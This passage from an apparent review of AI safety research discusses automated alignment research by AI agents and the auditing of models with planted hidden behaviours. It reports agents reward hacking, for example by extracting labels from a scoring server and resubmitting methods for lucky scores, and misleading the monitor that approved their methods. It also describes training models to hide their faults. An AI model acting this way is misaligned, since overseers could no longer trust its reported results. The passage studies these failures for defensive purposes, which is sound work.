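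In the example above, going from 0.23 to 0.97 would mean almost 15 more correct answers in every 100, far more than sampling error would produce even on a test of only a few hundred questions. But the comparison between the researchers and the agents was uneven. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. People who ran as many experiments might also have scored much higher. The result does show that a laboratory can make a lot of progress on this kind of problem for $18,000.

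The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, which they described as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). One agent was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with methods that need no labels, and another was to try tools for examining a model's internal workings. For comparison, nine more agents started without directions. They soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and progressed more slowly. Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

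In development runs, agents did worse when given more detailed instructions. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than those with no prescribed workflow, which tended to check uncertain assumptions with a small experiment before running a full one. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also hurt their performance, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible did not work. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

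Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people's only meaningful role in the research was to set the agents' directions. This seems wrong, since people also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided which results counted as cheating. The agents did fairly well without assigned directions, but they needed a problem and a score to start.

### How one of the methods works

One method the agents found assumes that the teacher's labels may be wrong and estimates how reliable each one is. On the chat data, it starts by having the untrained student choose between the two replies several times, with different wordings and with the replies in both orders. The average gives the student's initial preference, and the spread shows how consistent that preference is.

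Next, the method estimates how often the teacher's labels are wrong on different kinds of example. It has no correct labels, so it searches for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most probable, given the student's predictions. These rates can vary with the teacher's confidence and with how consistent the student's predictions were.

Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being the preferred one, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is right and 40% of the time when A is right. The probability that A is right is

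(0.7 × 0.4)/(0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%

so the corrected label still favours A. If the teacher were more reliable, with rates of 90% and 10%, the probability of A would fall to about 21%. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its new predictions replace its initial opinions. The method then estimates the teacher's errors again and repeats the training, for two rounds in all.

This method scored 0.78. A simpler one, which trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident and then on all of them, scored 0.68. The best of the five that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It adjusts the student until its choices are confident and do not depend on which reply comes first, then averages the predictions of 16 trained copies. Averaging tends to improve accuracy by itself, so if the ceiling came from a single trained model, part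 of the 0.93 may reflect the number of copies rather than better use of the teacher.

The agents could also have reached high scores by adding more and more tricks that work on only one dataset. To check, the researchers tracked the length of the code and had Claude rate its complexity. Complexity rose with the scores at first, then levelled off while the scores kept rising. This is somewhat reassuring, although a short method can also depend on the peculiarities of one dataset.

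### Whether the methods work elsewhere

The 0.97 probably overestimates the method's true performance, because the agents could submit to the same test without limit and the best of many attempts is partly luck. The agents could also use their scores to guide every decision, which helped them make better choices. Burns and colleagues had found that using the correct answers just to decide when to stop training raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks. They did not count this as a valid method, because a real supervisor would not have the correct answers.

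Wen and colleagues therefore took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding. They allowed the numerical settings to be retuned but nothing else to be changed. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The mathematics score is good evidence that the chat result was not mainly luck.

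The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on predictions the student made before any training, when the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics. Someone who had tested the method only on chat and mathematics would have had good reason to trust it on code too.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues, in their full account, identify it as the label-correcting method described above, which had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the best methods would do at that scale.

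The trial failed because Sonnet 4's initial preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had read those preferences from a single word of output, A or B, and they suspect that letting the model reason first would have worked better. One failed attempt with a crude setup is weak evidence that methods from small models cannot transfer to large ones, but it is the study's only test of such transfer and gives developers no reason to expect success. A later trial on a different task, which Anthropic says closed 65% of a safety gap in 60 hours, does not show whether methods transfer from small models, because the agent worked on a large model from the start.

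### Raising the score without solving the problem

Wen and colleagues tried to make cheating difficult. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. The agents still found several kinds of reward hacking that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data that happened to correlate with the right answers. Others repeatedly selected lucky training runs or extracted correct labels from the scoring server. On coding, agents ran the solutions to see which worked, bypassing both the teacher and the student.

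When the researchers blocked one hack, the agents found another. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and kept hacking. The researchers used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to hack. They kept mathematics and coding for testing whether ideas transferred, because the agents had found ways to solve those tasks without learning from the teacher or drawing on what the student already knew.

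The usual safeguard against such shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues had included these tests from the beginning. The mathematics questions came from a difficult American competition, and the coding questions were harder than those used in training. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed the tests.

One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. If that is true of competition problems as well as easier ones, a student that always picks the most common answer will do well on both without learning anything from its teacher. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data, and it is hard to choose such data without suspecting what the shortcut is. Wen and colleagues recommend having agents work on several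 domains and datasets at once, then testing their ideas on entirely new ones. Anthropic used several benchmarks and separate held-out tests in its later study of ten alignment failures.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. They can't be certain they found every hack, since they had predicted none of them. The transfer results reduce this worry for the best method, because a trick that worked only on the chat data would not have scored 0.94 on mathematics. But the results do not rule out a trick that works on all three datasets and would fail on a new one.

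### Designing the test becomes the hard part

Because the researchers had the correct answers, they could rely on the server's score, such as 79.4% accuracy for a student's predictions, instead of trusting the agents' own account of their results. But they still had to decide whether the student had reached that accuracy by a legitimate method. Picking the most common answer is a good way to solve mathematics problems, and it was cheating here only because the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher. The researchers could not have used any score to distinguish this shortcut from learning from the teacher.

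Nobody can calculate a PGR for the problem developers eventually want to solve. If people cannot judge a superhuman model's work, they have no correct labels for training a ceiling model. Developers would have to choose a method by its scores on smaller models and then trust it on the larger one, and that step failed in the trial with Sonnet 4.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. At $22 an hour per agent, a laboratory can try hundreds of ideas that researchers would not have had time to test, and Anthropic suggests that this volume may make up for the agents' poor sense of which ideas are promising. The volume also makes flaws in the scoring matter more. A slightly flawed metric may do little harm when two people spend a week on it, but nine agents with unlimited submissions will probably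 find the flaw.

People designed the metric in this experiment. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over that work eventually, and they think metrics designed by agents are more likely to contain flaws that people miss. Each flaw would affect all later research that uses the metric.

The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether evaluating research is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues report that they could understand all of the agents' methods, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports the view that evaluation is easier, although much of the checking relied on the answer key. The researchers expect agents to produce ideas that are harder to verify if developers reward the agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

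Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method of weak-to-strong supervision could extend automated research to fuzzy tasks, for instance by training agents to judge how well a research project is planned. Developers could not then directly check whether the training had worked, so they would have to rely on the method's record on tasks with known answers.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to get known answers for work that is harder to score. Experimenters could give agents the records of a research project that finished after the agents' training data ended, and see whether the agents reach the conclusions that proved correct. Or they could use questions that specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard, with the specialists' verdicts as the answer key. Either approach would test an agent's judgement as well as its ability to raise a score, but only on questions that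 people have already answered.

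## Experiments in which AI researchers are scored on safety benchmarks

Most alignment failures have no answer key, but researchers have published benchmarks for many of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to raise scores on such benchmarks. The agents raised scores for all ten failures they worked on, but it is less clear how much better a model behaves when its score goes up.

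The study's first version, from August 2026, had "reliably" in its title. The researchers later removed the word and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which people have already studied and know how to measure.

### The research loop

Chen and colleagues ran a separate search for each failure, on target models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. At the start of each search, four agents read earlier papers and wrote a shared guide to existing methods, with enough detail to reproduce them. Five automated researchers then worked on the failure in parallel. Each read the guide and the results so far, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and picked one.

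Before training anything, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method's motivation, training objective, data and settings. The system then locked the text so that the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the score. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason. But even with locked papers, the best score among many methods can still be partly due to luck.

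Next, a monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, answers written by the agent or another leading model, or data from a model larger than the target. Without these rules, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected methods whose description was wrong or left out something important.

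The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had submitted predictions instead, and could work out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time. That is much harder to do with a trained model. The agents in the new study knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising for but never saw the test questions. The held-out data was stored under a separate user account, and the agents had no permission to read it.

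Scores and code went onto a shared leaderboard, where other agents could build on them. Each search ran for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. Most searches covered 150 to 220 methods.

### How the score works

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the closed fraction, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

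closed fraction = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the target model's score before the new training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. On one hallucination benchmark, the target model started at 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.746 would close 40% of the gap.

The formula resembles the PGR, but it compares the score with a perfect one instead of a trained model's ceiling. Even a model that behaves perfectly may be unable to get a perfect score, because benchmarks contain mistakes. The researchers checked about 25 examples from each benchmark by hand. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, even if 25 checked labels are all correct, about 11% of all the labels could still be wrong.

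To combine the benchmarks, they used the geometric mean, which multiplies the closed fractions and takes the root. Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third. The ordinary average is 0.53, which looks like a success, but the geometric mean is

∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0) = 0

If the third benchmark rises to 0.1, the geometric mean jumps to 0.4. An agent therefore has a strong reason to work on its weakest benchmark, and it can't make up for failing one by doing very well on the others.

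The combined score can hide large differences between benchmarks. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only about 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% of the gap on the third.

The researchers also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that clearly damaged one of them. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise alone would rarely lower all ten scores, so the methods that improved safety probably also made the models somewhat less useful. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the revised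 paper describes capability as "largely" preserved, which fits the data better.

### Gains on the benchmarks and beyond them

The table gives the best score for each failure. The researchers later tried a leading method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original target.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
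| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
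| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

For every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. This is stronger evidence when the held-out benchmark differs more from the ones the agents optimised on. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark tested a model that uses tools, which the other benchmarks did not. For power seeking, it was a set of new games from a collection that the agents had already optimised on. The researchers deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that test the same underlying problem as the others. The deception results therefore cover only lying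 under pressure from a user, and a method that fixes this may not fix lying on instruction.

The gains also held on the larger models. Most methods generate training data from the model they are training, so testing them on a larger model meant running the whole procedure again. For four of the failures, the larger model came from a different developer, which is good evidence that these methods do not depend on the quirks of one model. But the largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is still small by commercial standards.

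The last test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations with the target and another scores the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The researchers did not use Petri to choose the methods, so of the tests in the main study, this one is the least affected by that selection. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

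The agents' fixes for deception and prompt injection looked about equally good on the benchmarks, where each closed about 80% of the gap, but they differed widely in three-turn audits. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the distance to the best possible score of 1. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the distance.

Methods at the top of the leaderboard also did little better in the audits than those in the middle. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5, only 0.4 worse than the winner. The researchers audited just four methods for each of these two failures, too few to tell whether the gains really stop. They may stop because the benchmarks cannot guide further improvement or because the small models have reached their limit, or they may continue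 too slowly for the audits to detect. One method at the bottom of the deception ranking had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse in the audits, where it scored 8.1.

In another experiment, agents could test only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. Their best method on sycophancy scored 34%, compared with 23% for the best method from agents without this restriction. But the higher-scoring method did worse in audits, where it was barely better than no training. On power seeking, the best methods with and without the restriction both scored 41%, but the surprising one was much safer in audits.

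### Why one benchmark is not enough

To test whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had a team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two parts of a different benchmark, Tensor Trust, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, meaning it made the model worse on the second part.

Chen and colleagues also tried this method on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, where it closed 69% of the gap. If InjecAgent had been the only held-out test, the method would have seemed to generalise very well. The main study used only one held-out benchmark for each failure, so passing that benchmark is weaker evidence than it appears, and the audits matter more.

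The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and every team raised the score on its own benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's best-scoring method on three other benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose on one of the three benchmarks and fell on the other two.

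An agent scored on a single benchmark can also do well by making the model refuse more requests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%. In the worst case, a model complied with 6% of harmless requests, though the researchers required at least 58%.

A shortcut for one benchmark is less likely to work on several that differ in wording, subject and scoring. In the main jailbreak search, for example, the benchmarks contained harmful requests disguised with added strings of characters, role-play or rewording. A method that stopped only the role-play attacks would have scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues recommend optimising for as many benchmarks as possible, which seems right, although they did not test how much each additional one helps. Adding benchmarks does not help with a flaw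 they all share, such as counting vague answers as honest.

The study *automated alignment runs are hard to study* found that agents often misunderstand the intent of an alignment task when a metric is used as a proxy for it. Independent runs also tended to arrive at the same strategies and failures, so repeating a search is a poor way to find out whether its metric is misleading the agents.

### Comparing the agents with human researchers

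Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen's team implemented each idea, trained the target model with it three times and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

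The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It closed 82% of the gap on deception, compared with 68% for the best human idea, and 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10%. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic reports a much larger difference for deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for humans. This comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage, because the 85% is the average of the best methods from several complete searches, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas.

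Even comparing the best human idea with the best agent result is unfair. The participants never saw how their ideas scored and had no chance to revise them, while each agent result is the best of about 150 attempts and so partly luck. Because the score is a geometric mean, an idea that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero, and an agent can see which benchmark caused this and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison.

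The agents' advantage seems to have come mostly from trying again. They took 9.7 hours to overtake the best human idea on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks, so their early attempts were no better than the best human idea. Repeated attempts by agents are also cheap. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $128, plus the graphics processors, while eight hours of a participant's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

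The best human and agent ideas for reducing deception had a lot in common. The target model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it might say Sydney if the user offered a tip or a document in the prompt said Sydney was the capital. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question. This could teach the model to contradict anything added to a question, so the agent's method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by always disagreeing. The human proposal also included true statements, but it concentrated on prompts where the model had given in to pressure.

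Agents scored about the same in the 30 searches that started from a human idea as in the 30 that did not. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, agents with assigned directions had progressed faster. Human ideas may not have helped in the newer study because all the agents had read a survey of published methods, most of which were presumably invented by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used a single technique from the published literature. The result therefore does not show that agents can manage without human ideas.

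### Training a more capable model

Most of these experiments used a very capable model to improve much weaker ones. Developers may eventually want a model they already trust to align a more capable successor. They would also need to fix many failures at once, and a fix for one can make another worse.

Chen and colleagues first tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, using Petri audits as the score because running dozens of benchmarks would have taken too long. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. Improving one behaviour rarely made another significantly worse.

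The main drawback was again reduced helpfulness. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 out of 100 but failed the check for excessive refusal. The best attempt that passed scored 22, and only just passed. When agents make hundreds of attempts, a model that refuses slightly too often can pass the check by luck.

The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training, but not most of the training that Anthropic gave the released model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score,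 compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is encouraging, because a small amount of well-chosen data can produce most of the measured improvement in a large commercial model. But the comparison favours Sonnet 5, which tried to raise the audit score directly and kept its best result. The main study had used Petri as a separate test of methods that agents developed on benchmarks. Here Petri was the target, so a high score may partly reflect what this particular audit rewards.

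Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That procedure must address much more than ten failures, and the checkpoint had already received some alignment training. A fair comparison would need to measure everything the production training is meant to achieve.

The trial is also weak evidence that a model can align one much more capable than itself. The two models have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability (156 for Sonnet 5 and 158 for the Opus checkpoint). More importantly, Sonnet 5 received an audit score for each attempt, so it did not have to recognise bad behaviour itself, which is the hard part of supervising a more capable model. If the Opus checkpoint had a fault that the audit could not detect, Sonnet 5 would have had no reason to correct it. The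 researchers did reject solutions that made the model more likely to show awareness of being tested, but a model could recognise a test without showing it.

### Attempts to cheat

After each search, a monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed any that looked suspicious. Opus confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent designed training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, an agent misled the monitor that approved the methods. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

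The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues give no estimate of how much it missed. If it missed half, the true rate would be nearly 5%, and one of the winning methods could be among the missed cases.

Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating. If it does not recognise a shortcut as cheating while it works on a method, it may not recognise it in a transcript either. The researchers could better estimate what the monitor missed by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it had cleared, or by planting cheating for it to find.

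Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder to raise its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its luckiest runs.

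### Failures that the benchmarks miss

In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues argued that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is better because fallible people also design benchmarks. Fixing the test in advance prevents an agent from talking a reviewer into accepting a weak result, but it does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that has no such test, and good benchmark results are little evidence that agents can be trusted with that research.

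Agents also cannot work on a failure that nobody has measured. Some failures are too new to have a benchmark, and others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one but could become dangerous in stronger models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI systems from what developers knew about earlier generations. Such a model would probably be least useful for failures unlike any seen before.

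Other failures may take a long time to appear. The agents could try 150 methods because each needed only about half an hour of training and a short evaluation. If a failure emerged only after an AI system had worked on a task for three days, five agents, each testing one method at a time, would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They propose training models to predict which methods will work, so that agents can run the long tests on only the most promising ones.

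The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A developer might remove a model's tendency to exploit flawed tests, then train it on programming problems with flawed tests. The tendency could return if exploiting those tests earned a reward. The developer would have to repeat the benchmarks and audits after the later training to find out.

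## Tests of AI auditors on models with planted faults

An auditor that finds nothing wrong with a model may have missed a fault, just as Chen and colleagues' monitor may have missed some cheating. Researchers can measure how often an auditor misses faults by testing it on model organisms, which are models they have planted faults in.

Marks (2025) explains in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that the planted fault in a model organism lets researchers check whether an auditor found a problem they know is there. With an ordinary model, they can check only whether the problems the auditor reports are real.

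### From human teams to AI auditors

The first large test of this kind used human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, which was to do whatever reward models rate highly, and asked four teams to identify it. A reward model is a program that replaces human raters during reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has flaws that a model can exploit. The trained model could state its goal but normally did not. Three of the four teams identified the goal.

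With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Running more trials is hard because expert auditors are scarce and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same position as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and examine its internal activity. In one run, the internal activity suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

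The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs. It tended to stick to an early idea. When Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

This is a large gain, but smaller than repeated runs might have produced. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will find the goal 43% of the time, and at least one of ten will find it 75% of the time. The combining agent, which had to recognise one correct report among many wrong ones, therefore probably missed the right answer in some cases where a run had found it. Both figures may also overstate how well the agent would do on a new model, since Bricken and colleagues used this one to develop it.

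The researchers built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and in 88% of runs its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### AuditBench

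A test on one model with one hidden goal is weak evidence of how auditors will do on other faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 different behaviours across 56 models. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

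The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript training, the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that revealed the behaviour in PRISM-4, and then starts to behave as the documents describe.

When asked, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. A model with something to hide would presumably confess less often, so the researchers trained all of them not to confess. The milder version of this training used only rewritten answers that reveal nothing. The stronger version also used the model's original confessions as examples to avoid, and it cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. Two ways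 of planting each of the 14 behaviours and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if an AI judge found the true behaviour among the ten guesses. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648. The table shows some of the results.

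| Tool added to ordinary conversation | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sends messages and reads the replies | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A helper model writes many opening passages, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes what a user might say next, in many different settings | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target has to begin its answers with words the helper has chosen | 51.6% |
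| The same three tools without a helper | The agent has to write every input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries of 50 suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the target's internal activity to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The success of the best tool, text completion with a helper, depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. Given the overall rate of 58.0%, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. Document-trained models were trained on thousands of pages about their own fault, so they may reproduce some of that material when they continue plain text. The training data would not usually include a written description of a fault that arose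 by accident.

The hardest targets were the transcript-trained models with the stronger training against confession. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on them, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the agent's success rate.

Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity did poorly overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on both groups with the stronger training. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that looking inside a model will reveal faults that conversation does not, although a more capable agent might have used the same tools better.

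These percentages are less precise than 896 independent runs would make them, because each tool's 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours, with 64 runs for each. If the correlation between runs on the same behaviour is 0.5, the design effect is 32.5, and the 896 runs give about as much information as 28 independent ones. The standard error of a success rate is then about 9 percentage points instead of 1.6. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, since every tool was tested on the same models. But the researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised some scores.

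AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model has a planted fault, the agent knows this, and nine of its ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. In a real audit, nine wrong guesses would take a lot of work to investigate, and the agent might make ten wrong guesses about a model that has no fault.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, without involving an agent. Some tools that did well on this check gave the agent little or no help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

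In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it. With prefilling, the agent often made the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway. The versions with a helper worked better largely because they generated 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, so they didn't depend on the agent's persistence.

A tool could also distract the agent. Petri's summaries come from a standard set of scenarios, many about sabotage. Agents that read them sent the target about a third as many messages of their own, and half of these agents used those messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

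In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A tool that reads the model's internal activity showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

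Confirming a guess is fairly easy once someone has made it. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it had a list of active internal features, several of them about governing AI. The agent learned from the list what subject to ask about, and then needed only a few questions.

### What repeated audits add

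A developer can easily run an AI auditor ten times instead of once. How much this helps depends on why single runs fail. If the auditor finds a model's fault with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an auditor succeeds in half of all runs across a set of test models. If its chance of success on each run is 50% for every model, at least one of ten runs will find the fault 99.9% of the time. But the auditor might instead always succeed on half the models and always fail on the rest, in which case one run per model finds half the faults and more runs find no others.

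This greatly affects how much confidence repeated clean audits can give. Suppose the auditor never raises false alarms, and a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a fault of this kind. One clean run lowers that chance to 11%, whether the auditor has a 50% chance of catching the fault in every model or always catches it in half the models and never in the rest. After ten clean runs, the chance is about 0.02% in the first case but still 11% in the second. The developer can't tell which case applies from the 50% average, and needs the success rate on each test model separately.

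In AuditBench, the agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. With ordinary conversation, it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so repeating the audit could add little. It found a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If those 17 successes were spread evenly over the four models with this behaviour, ten runs per model would find it about 95% of the time. If 16 came from one model and the last from another, ten runs per model would find it only about 37% of the time, on average across the four models. Repetition helps little with behaviours that the agent almost never finds.

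Running a second audit with a different tool may help more than repeating the first. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the deference in 41 of 64 runs, although it did worse on animal welfare, with 37 of 64. If success rates were the same on all four models, one run with Petri and one without would find the deference 74% of the time, compared with 46% for two runs without it. Combining the two approaches would not help with a fault that neither can bring out.

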